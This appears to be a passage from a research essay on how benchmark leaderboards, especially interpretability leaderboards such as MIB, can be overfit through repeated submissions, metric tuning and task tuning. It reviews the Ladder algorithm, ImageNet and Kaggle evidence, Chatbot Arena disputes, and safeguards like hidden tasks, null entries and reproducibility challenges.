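The bound no longer holds once entrants use earlier scores to design later entries. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on competitions where each entry is a list of answers. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no questions with secret answers. An entrant who knows nothing about them submits 100 lists of coin flips and keeps those that score above 50%. The entrant then takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each question and submits the result. On these particular questions, each kept list is right slightly more often than chance (about 51.3% of the time), and the vote adds up the small advantages. These are the approximate average results:

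| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt prove that this kind of inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the size of the test set. If the entries are unrelated, the inflation of the best score by luck grows much more slowly, roughly with √(log k / n).

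MIB entrants submit circuits instead of answers, so they couldn't run exactly this attack. But because MIB publishes private-test scores while the leaderboard is open, they could run a slower version by changing a circuit, checking whether its private score rises, and keeping the changes that help. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, avoids this problem by splitting its hidden data in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout, and the organisers use the private part once, at the end, to decide the winner. MIB's private split therefore works more like Kaggle's public part. The 2025 competition allowed two submissions a week, so a team that used every slot for ten weeks would have seen 20 scores.

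### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give entrants less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.02, four entries that score 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.84 appear on the board as 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84, so the entrant doesn't learn that the second entry was slightly better than the first or that the third was worse.

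The proof relies on how few different histories an entrant can see. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each update raises the score by at least the margin, so a margin of 0.02 allows only about 50 updates, however many entries someone submits. Blum and Hardt count every sequence of published scores that could occur and apply the bound for fixed entries to all the entries those sequences could lead to. The resulting error is at most on the order of

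(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

This bound barely grows with the number of entries, but it shrinks slowly as the test set grows. For 20 entries, the formula gives about 0.21 with 1,000 examples and 0.52 with 50, ignoring a constant factor. A bound of 0.52 is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses a randomised version of the Ladder to improve the dependence on test-set size from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), which still doesn't help much with 50 examples. These are worst-case bounds, and the Ladder may do much better against ordinary entrants.

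The margin is awkward to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A new entry must beat the old best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If the two entries disagree on five of 50 questions and the new one is right on four of those, it leads by 0.06. The margin is about 0.044, so the leaderboard updates. If the new entry is right on only three, it leads by 0.02 and the leaderboard doesn't change. Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic.

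They ran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition through this version, and the rankings came out almost the same as Kaggle's. They also used the private data to compare the leader of the public board with each of the next nine entries. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only two differed significantly from the leader.

The Ladder gives only limited protection against repeated entries. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. It also cannot rule out that the best of many entries scored well partly by luck. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k entries and n test examples, no scoring system can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even when all the entries are fixed in advance.

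### The winner's luck

This remaining luck is large on MIB's smaller splits. Suppose 20 entries each have a true accuracy of 0.9 and make their mistakes independently. With 50 test examples, the standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks about 0.08 better than it is (the exact figure is 0.07, because accuracy can't exceed 1). With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.0095 and the winner looks about 0.018 better. This happens even without tuning and on data nobody has seen.

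In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on 14 language model benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the result to the full number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Estimated inflation of the top score |
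|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 points |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 500 | 173 | 0.90 points |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.18 points |

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues tested their correction for winners' scores by picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winners' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. They note that this error also affects private benchmarks, and that halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

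These estimates are smaller than the 7 or 8 points in the example because real entries are neither equally good nor independent. On the telecom benchmark, one model was clearly ahead, so luck had little effect on which model won. Models also tend to fail on the same tasks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which allows a test set to be reused more times before overfitting becomes a problem. If two entries fail on the same hard questions, an unlucky draw of questions lowers both scores and leaves their order unchanged. Several MIB entries start from the same integrated-gradients scores, so the same probably applies to them.

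### ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers had reused some test sets for years before anyone checked the damage. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 by repeating the original steps for collecting and labelling images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The drop on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the classifiers finished in almost the same order, and on ImageNet the new accuracy followed a straight line:

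new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A classifier with 80% accuracy on the old test set gets about 68.6% on the new images, and one with 70% gets about 57.5%, so a 10-point lead becomes an 11-point lead. On CIFAR-10, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into tuning to the old images, a difference in kind between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for only about one point. The newest classifiers lost the least, although they came after years of experiments on the same images and should have lost the most if tuning caused most of the rest. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest new images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly, so they attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

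The ranking was less stable among close competitors. ImageNet's top classifier fell to third on the new images and the fourth-place classifier rose to first, but the two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old images.

Recht and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the change in images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by studying 120 Kaggle competitions, most of which split their public and private data at random. Among the competitions scored on accuracy, the largest had 35,247 submissions. Public and private scores agreed closely, and even among the top tenth of submissions the gap was typically under one point.

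Of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, five had larger gaps. One had not split its data at random. Three had a public or private part with only 90, 100 or 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as a safeguard.

Private scores decide who wins a Kaggle competition, so entrants have a reason not to tune to the public scores, but some still do. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team in first place on the public board finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score.

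### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed test set. Users of the website write a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. The test seems hard to overfit because users keep asking new questions.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Selecting the best of many noisy scores produces the winner's luck described above. Singh and colleagues simulated this and found a large gain, though they give it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

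They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so a gap of this size is expected by chance. Even so, a company could gain places by submitting the same model twice and publishing the better result.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a variance that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6% of votes against the lower-rated model. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

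The operators are right that new votes remove the luck, provided nobody uses them to choose the version. A company that used private tests to find a version that is actually better has done nothing wrong. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several private versions. The site marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes cast after the release.

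New votes don't fix the other problem Singh and colleagues studied, training on the Arena's own questions. They trained three copies of a small model with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data taken from the site. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, their accuracy was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The gain was therefore specific to the kind of question Arena users ask. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set judged by a language model, which is a fair objection to the size of the gain. But the same users would write next month's questions, so a model trained on their earlier ones would keep much of its advantage.

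### Do explanation leaderboards resemble the reassuring cases?

Only three teams entered MIB's 2025 circuit track, with eight methods in total. That is far fewer entries than in the Kaggle competitions where Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. With so few entries and so few scores returned to entrants, nobody has had much opportunity to tune a method to the private split.

MIB is closer in size to Kaggle's outliers. Its private circuit-track splits have 50 to 1,188 examples, well below the suggested 10,000. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier research in which scores were often lower on fresh test data than on the data used to choose settings, especially for datasets of around 1,000 examples or fewer. Entrants have all of OpenAI's test data from the start, which is a different weakness.

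The bound above for accuracy doesn't apply to CPR, because CPR is a ratio of average logit differences, which have no upper limit. A few extreme prompts could therefore have a large influence on the score. MIB's baselines mostly scored almost the same on the public and private tests, which suggests that the noise is modest.

Modest noise could reverse the order of entries with close scores. In the private-test results that Arad and colleagues published, for example, the hybrid ensemble scored 1.19 on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 and the sequential ensemble scored 1.16, on a test of 50 questions. In the causal-variable track, where most scores are accuracies, the non-linear featurizers gained 0 to 4 points on multiple choice. Four points is two answers out of 50, although averaging over a model's layers probably reduces the noise somewhat.

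The ranking of ImageNet classifiers held up partly because their accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so most of the gaps were much larger than chance could produce. The same reasoning suggests that large gaps on MIB will hold up on new examples and that close scores are best treated as ties.

### Gains that survive on new data

A large gap in scores that persists on new examples can still come from a flaw in how the score is defined. A larger test set reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct such a flaw. For example, a circuit that favours the right answer twice as strongly as the model does has a faithfulness of 2, whether the test has 50 prompts or a million. A larger hidden set would only measure that excess more precisely.

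A hidden test set limits tuning to the sample but does nothing to prevent tuning to the metric, since an entry that exploits the formula does so on any data. This explains how MAttr could win on private data in 2026 with a lead that was mostly overshoot. The Ladder would not have stopped it either, because a lead of 3.65 exceeds any reasonable margin.

A hidden test set doesn't protect against task tuning either, for a similar reason. MIB's private splits contain new examples of the same tasks, run on the same four models, so a method that works well only on tasks of that kind can still score well on them.

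## How could a leaderboard make tuning visible?

Organisers can expose tuning by scoring the same entry several times, changing one thing each time, such as the examples, the tasks or the metric. A gain from better explanations should survive most of these changes, while one from tuning should shrink when the organisers change whatever the team tuned to.

### One entry, four gains

Suppose a new method reaches the top of a circuit leaderboard. Metrics have different scales, so the organisers divide each gain by the baseline's lead over a random ranking:

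gain = (entry − baseline) / (baseline − random ranking).

A gain of 1 means that the entry improves on the baseline by as much as the baseline improves on a random ranking. These scores are invented:

| What the organisers change | Random ranking | Baseline | Entry | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (official score) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Fresh examples | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| New tasks | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
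| Second metric, original examples | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.1 |

The gain barely falls on fresh examples, so there is little sign of sample tuning. The drop of 0.1 may be noise. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs is about 0.2 by Chanin's formula.

New tasks also bring new examples, so the gain of 1.2 on new tasks should be compared with the gain of 1.9 on new examples from the old tasks, a drop of 0.7, or 37%. The drop could come from tuning to the old tasks, or from the baseline already doing well on the new ones. The average can also mislead, because a method that gains 2.4 on half of the new tasks and nothing on the rest would also average 1.2. Publishing the result for each task would show how evenly the gain is spread. The method still beats the baseline, on average, on tasks its developers had not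 seen.

On the second metric, 95% of the gain disappears. If that metric is sound, the method mostly improved at something specific to the official score, as MAttr did by overshooting. But the second metric may be flawed. Its scores may already be near the maximum, as on the model-task pairs where integrated gradients scored 0.99 for compactness. It may even rank good explanations below bad ones, as one version of SCR did on Chanin's synthetic data. The baseline's lead over the random ranking shows only that the metric can separate a reasonable method from chance. Organisers could run both metrics on models with a known mechanism and check which one ranks the true circuit above the alternatives.

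Readers can't tell from any of these drops what the developers intended. A team that deliberately exploited a flaw in the official score could get the same numbers as one that openly trained on the score, as MAttr's developers did, or one that never noticed the flaw.

### Fresh examples after the deadline

Organisers could detect sample tuning by freezing all entries at a deadline, creating new examples and scoring each entry on them once. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet years after its release, and Kaggle does something similar in its competitions, but MIB does not.

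Scoring on fresh examples would take little compute on MIB, because entrants submit finished circuits and the organisers don't have to rerun the methods that found them. Fresh examples are harder to supply for some tasks than for others. A template can produce any number of Mary-and-John sentences, but people have to write and check new science questions. For addition, there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, and MIB's training set has 34,400 examples, so entrants have probably seen nearly every sum. New sums would need larger numbers, which is arguably a new task.

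### Tasks and models revealed late

Organisers can catch task tuning by revealing some tasks or models only after submissions close. MIB's organisers included two little-studied tasks to discourage such tuning, but entrants knew about them in advance. If tasks were secret, entrants couldn't submit finished circuits and would have to give the organisers working code to run.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a software library that would make this easier. It includes 13 methods of finding circuits and stores all their results in one format. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, five of the six methods compared took between 25 and 140 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit, while ACDC took 55 minutes. Running times would grow quickly with more tasks and with models like Llama-3.1,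 which has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

CircuitKIT also speeds up the creation of new tasks. A user supplies a table of data and a template for turning each row into a prompt and its counterfactual. The library drops pairs whose two prompts have different lengths, because methods like attribution patching compare them word by word. It kept 265 of the 334 requests in a dataset for testing when a model refuses to help. Before any search starts, it checks for problems, such as a model that does the task too poorly for an explanation to make sense.

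Changing the tasks makes it harder to track progress, because a score of 2.5 on this year's tasks may be worse than 2.3 on last year's. Organisers could keep some tasks fixed and rerun old entries on the new ones, much as Recht and colleagues ran old classifiers on new images. If eight methods join and the organisers add three tasks each year, running every method on that year's new tasks takes 24 runs per model in the first year and 120 in the fifth.

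The old code also has to keep working. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that one of a published library's seven ways of searching for circuits crashed every time on the library's own standard task.

### More than one metric

Using several metrics can reveal tuning to one of them, because a method that exploits one formula may gain nothing on the others. CircuitKIT, for example, checks circuits in six ways. Two checks test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour after everything outside it is replaced, one using counterfactual values and the other using zeros or averages. The other four test whether the method finds a similar circuit from different data, whether the circuit holds up when the prompts are reworded, whether it beats baselines of the same size, and whether it works on a related task.

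These are single-run results for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, next to the number of attention heads each method found from the published hand-made circuit:

| Method | Faithfulness, counterfactual values | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads found, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP, a variant of integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
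| CD-T, which uses no gradients | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

On a leaderboard that used only counterfactual values, three methods would tie for first. On one that used only zeros, CD-T would win, although it found none of the known heads. ACDC scores low partly because its result was forced into a fixed number of components. The scores computed with zeros aren't necessarily more reliable, since Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness computed this way often ranks circuits wrongly.

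Mahale measured how much the choice of metric matters compared with other choices. The experiment was a search for Mary-and-John circuits in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the search method, the replacement values and the random seed. About half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "early layers, spread over many components". Pairs of circuits gave different statements 73% of the time. The two most common statements conflicted on whether the behaviour depends on early or late layers. Fixing the metric lowered the rate to 59%, and fixing any other single choice left it at 70% or higher.

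These results come from one task in one small model and don't measure anyone's tuning, but they suggest that a leaderboard's choice of metric affects which explanations it promotes. Fixing one metric for everyone makes scores comparable but doesn't remove that effect.

If entrants know every metric in the panel, they can train on all of them at once. Organisers could therefore keep some metrics secret until submissions close. On MIB this would take little extra computing, because the organisers would already have the circuits. But each round would need a new secret metric, because entrants would already know the old one.

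Secret metrics also leave entrants without a clear target. A team that built its method for CPR could fairly object to being judged by CMD, since the two scores were designed for different goals. As a compromise, the organisers could announce the goal, such as matching the model's behaviour as closely as possible, and keep secret only details such as which values replace the activations outside the circuit.

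Entrants also need to know that the organisers didn't choose the secret metrics after seeing the results. Mahale dealt with a similar suspicion by publishing the analysis plan before the main experiment, with one abstract drafted for each possible outcome. Organisers could deposit the secret metrics with a third party before the competition opens.

A practical task can also serve as a second metric. Seth and colleagues used each method's scores to choose 30% of Llama-3.2-3B to remove, then measured accuracy on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. The pruned model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit, 57.1% with integrated gradients and 51.9% with random choices. The original accuracy was 75.5%, so the model pruned with integrated gradients did worse than a coin flip, which would keep 66%.

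Across ten ways of scoring components, those with higher faithfulness under counterfactual values tended to do worse at pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one seed, and the correlation changes sign on other tasks. The faithful circuits could still be correct, because counterfactual values test which components distinguish one prompt from another, while pruning also damages the model if it removes components that every prompt needs.

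### Null entries

A null entry, such as a random ranking, explains nothing about the model, so its score shows how well a method can do without discovering anything. Null entries reveal flaws in metrics rather than in particular entrants. For example, a random ranking beat GradCAM on Pixel Flipping, which exposed the metric's flaw. OpenXAI and MIB both publish scores for random rankings. A leaderboard could require null entries and rescore them whenever it adds a task or changes a metric.

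The null entry has to match the real one in size. Mahale first compared all the discovered circuits with random ones and found that the random circuits gave more consistent statements. A few thousand large circuits caused this result. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in GPT-2 Small, so it always produces the same statement. Among circuits of the same size, two discovered circuits disagreed 27% of the time and two random ones 42%. MIB avoids this problem because it scores every ranking at the same nine sizes.

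CircuitKIT compares each circuit with random selections of the same size and with the components that have the largest weights. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits from integrated gradients scored 1.2 to 7.2 times as high as random selections in five of six models. In the sixth, the random selection scored zero or less, so the ratio was not meaningful. The ratio of 1.2 was for Gemma-2, where the same circuit had a perfect faithfulness score with counterfactual values. Circuits at this setting keep about 70% of a model's components, so a random selection also keeps much of what the task requires.

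An explanation of an untrained model is a tougher null entry. Méloux and colleagues argue for this comparison in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that several kinds of explanation method, including SAEs and feature attribution, also produce convincing results on networks with random weights.

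Their test works as follows:

1. Run the explanation method on the real model and record its score.
2. Make B randomised copies of the model, run the same method on each and record those scores.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 copies matches the real model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, p can fall to about 0.01.

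Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes trained on each layer of the language model BERT. Every probe told positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 untrained copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the untrained copies. Much of this information is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so comparing BERT with untrained copies measures what training added.

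Besides full randomisation, organisers can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. Each tests a different alternative explanation, so organisers would have to say which they chose. Several of these need only one run of the model or less, and 20 copies are enough for a basic test. An untrained copy takes more work on a leaderboard, because someone has to rerun the whole explanation method on it.

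MIB's rules would need changes before untrained models could serve as null entries. The circuit track divides by the full model's logit difference minus the empty circuit's. Both are close to zero in an untrained model, so the ratio could take almost any value. Random rankings, or models with only one randomised block, would work better in that track. The causal-variable track discards examples that the model gets wrong, which for an untrained model is almost all of them. The organisers would have to drop that rule for the null entries, but untrained models would then be a useful control for the non-linear featurizers.

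Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test a low bar, because it doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In their smallest example, the input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. An evaluator can distinguish the A-only circuit from the full mechanism by setting A to 0 when the input is 1. The model still outputs 1 because of B, but the A-only circuit outputs 0. A panel that included interventions like this would favour the circuit with both components.

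### Tuning budgets and repeated runs

An entry can take the lead because its developers tuned their own method more than they tuned the baselines. When Arora and colleagues gave integrated gradients ten steps instead of five, MAttr's lead over it for whole components shrank by nearly 40%.

Organisers could give every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget and require a log of every setting tried. The log would help readers judge sample tuning by showing how many chances an entry had to score well by luck. Belaid and colleagues used the simplest version of this rule for Compare-xAI, running every method once with its default settings.

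Any tuning budget favours some methods over others. An hour on GPT-2 Small allows about 54 trials of attribution patching but only one of ACDC. Counting trials instead of hours would let slow methods use far more computing than fast ones. A budget is also hard to enforce, because a team can leave its early experiments out of the log and organisers can verify only the runs on their own machines.

Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a lead is due to chance. In an extreme example from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated descriptions of SAE features, five descriptions of the same feature, generated with the same setup, scored from −0.47 to 0.53 on one measure and between 0.50 and 0.65 on another. An organiser could publish the smallest reliable difference next to each score and list entries that differ by less as tied.

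Running every entry with five seeds takes five times as long, which would raise ACDC's time on the smallest model from 55 minutes to more than four and a half hours. Consistent results across seeds can also give false reassurance. In Mahale's experiment, the seed only changed the sample of prompts, and fixing it left the rate of disagreement between statements almost unchanged, at 73%. A method can therefore return nearly the same circuit for every seed and a very different one when someone changes the metric.

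### Organisers who compute every score

If entrants compute their own scores, as on OpenXAI, small differences in code can look like differences between methods, and a team can report its best run. MIB's organisers score all circuits themselves, but they would also have to run the methods to check tuning budgets and seeds or to test on hidden tasks.

Running someone else's method can produce conflicting results, as it did when Zheng and colleagues tried IBCircuit. Before publishing a score, organisers could let entrants check the run for errors.

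Organisers also make mistakes, as the published tables for OpenXAI and the 2025 MIB competition show. If they publish their code and raw scores, outsiders can find such errors. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of leaderboards for AI agents, specifies the benchmark versions and random seeds it used so others can repeat the sampling.

### What a small leaderboard can manage

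Arad and colleagues received circuits from only three teams in 2025, and some teams may have left out models because they lacked computing power. Requiring five seeds and a full tuning log would probably reduce the number of teams further. If the organisers run everything, small groups can still enter, but someone has to pay for the computing.

Null entries, a second metric and fresh sentences from a template all give useful results even for a single method, and on MIB none of them requires rerunning it. Other checks need many entries. Recht and colleagues had tested many classifiers, so they could tell when one lost more accuracy than expected on new images. With eight methods, organisers can't easily tell whether a drop like the 0.7 in the invented example is unusual. They also can't learn much about whether two metrics agree, because a rank correlation across eight methods has to reach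 about 0.74 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

BlackboxNLP, the workshop that ran the MIB competition, took a different approach in 2026. Instead of asking for new methods, its Reproducibility Challenge asked participants to test results that others had already published. Participants could choose among four themes:

- **Baselines**: tune the competing methods properly, strengthen trivial baselines or add newer competitors.
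- **Ablation**: remove parts of a method to find out which ones produce its gains.
- **Generalisability**: try the method on other models, tasks or software.
- **Evaluation**: add other metrics, or ask people whether the explanations are useful.

Three of these themes closely match equal tuning budgets, new tasks and a second metric. In their call for papers, the BlackboxNLP organizers also encouraged random baselines and asked for effect sizes. The workshop took place in late October, but the challenge page gives no results, so it is too early to say how many published gains held up.

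The challenge explicitly welcomed negative results, which researchers usually struggle to publish. This gives outsiders a reason to run checks that a method's developers have little incentive to run. The challenge also divides the computation among teams, because each team tests only the papers it chooses.

But volunteers tend to test well-known methods with public code, so a less prominent entry may never be retested. Teams also choose their own checks, so their results won't produce a ranking. A leaderboard could combine the two approaches by paying outsiders to test the top entry in each round.

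The idea has support beyond interpretability research. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, announced in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* that it would try out an official track for these papers in 2026. Its partner for the track is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which also inspired BlackboxNLP's version.
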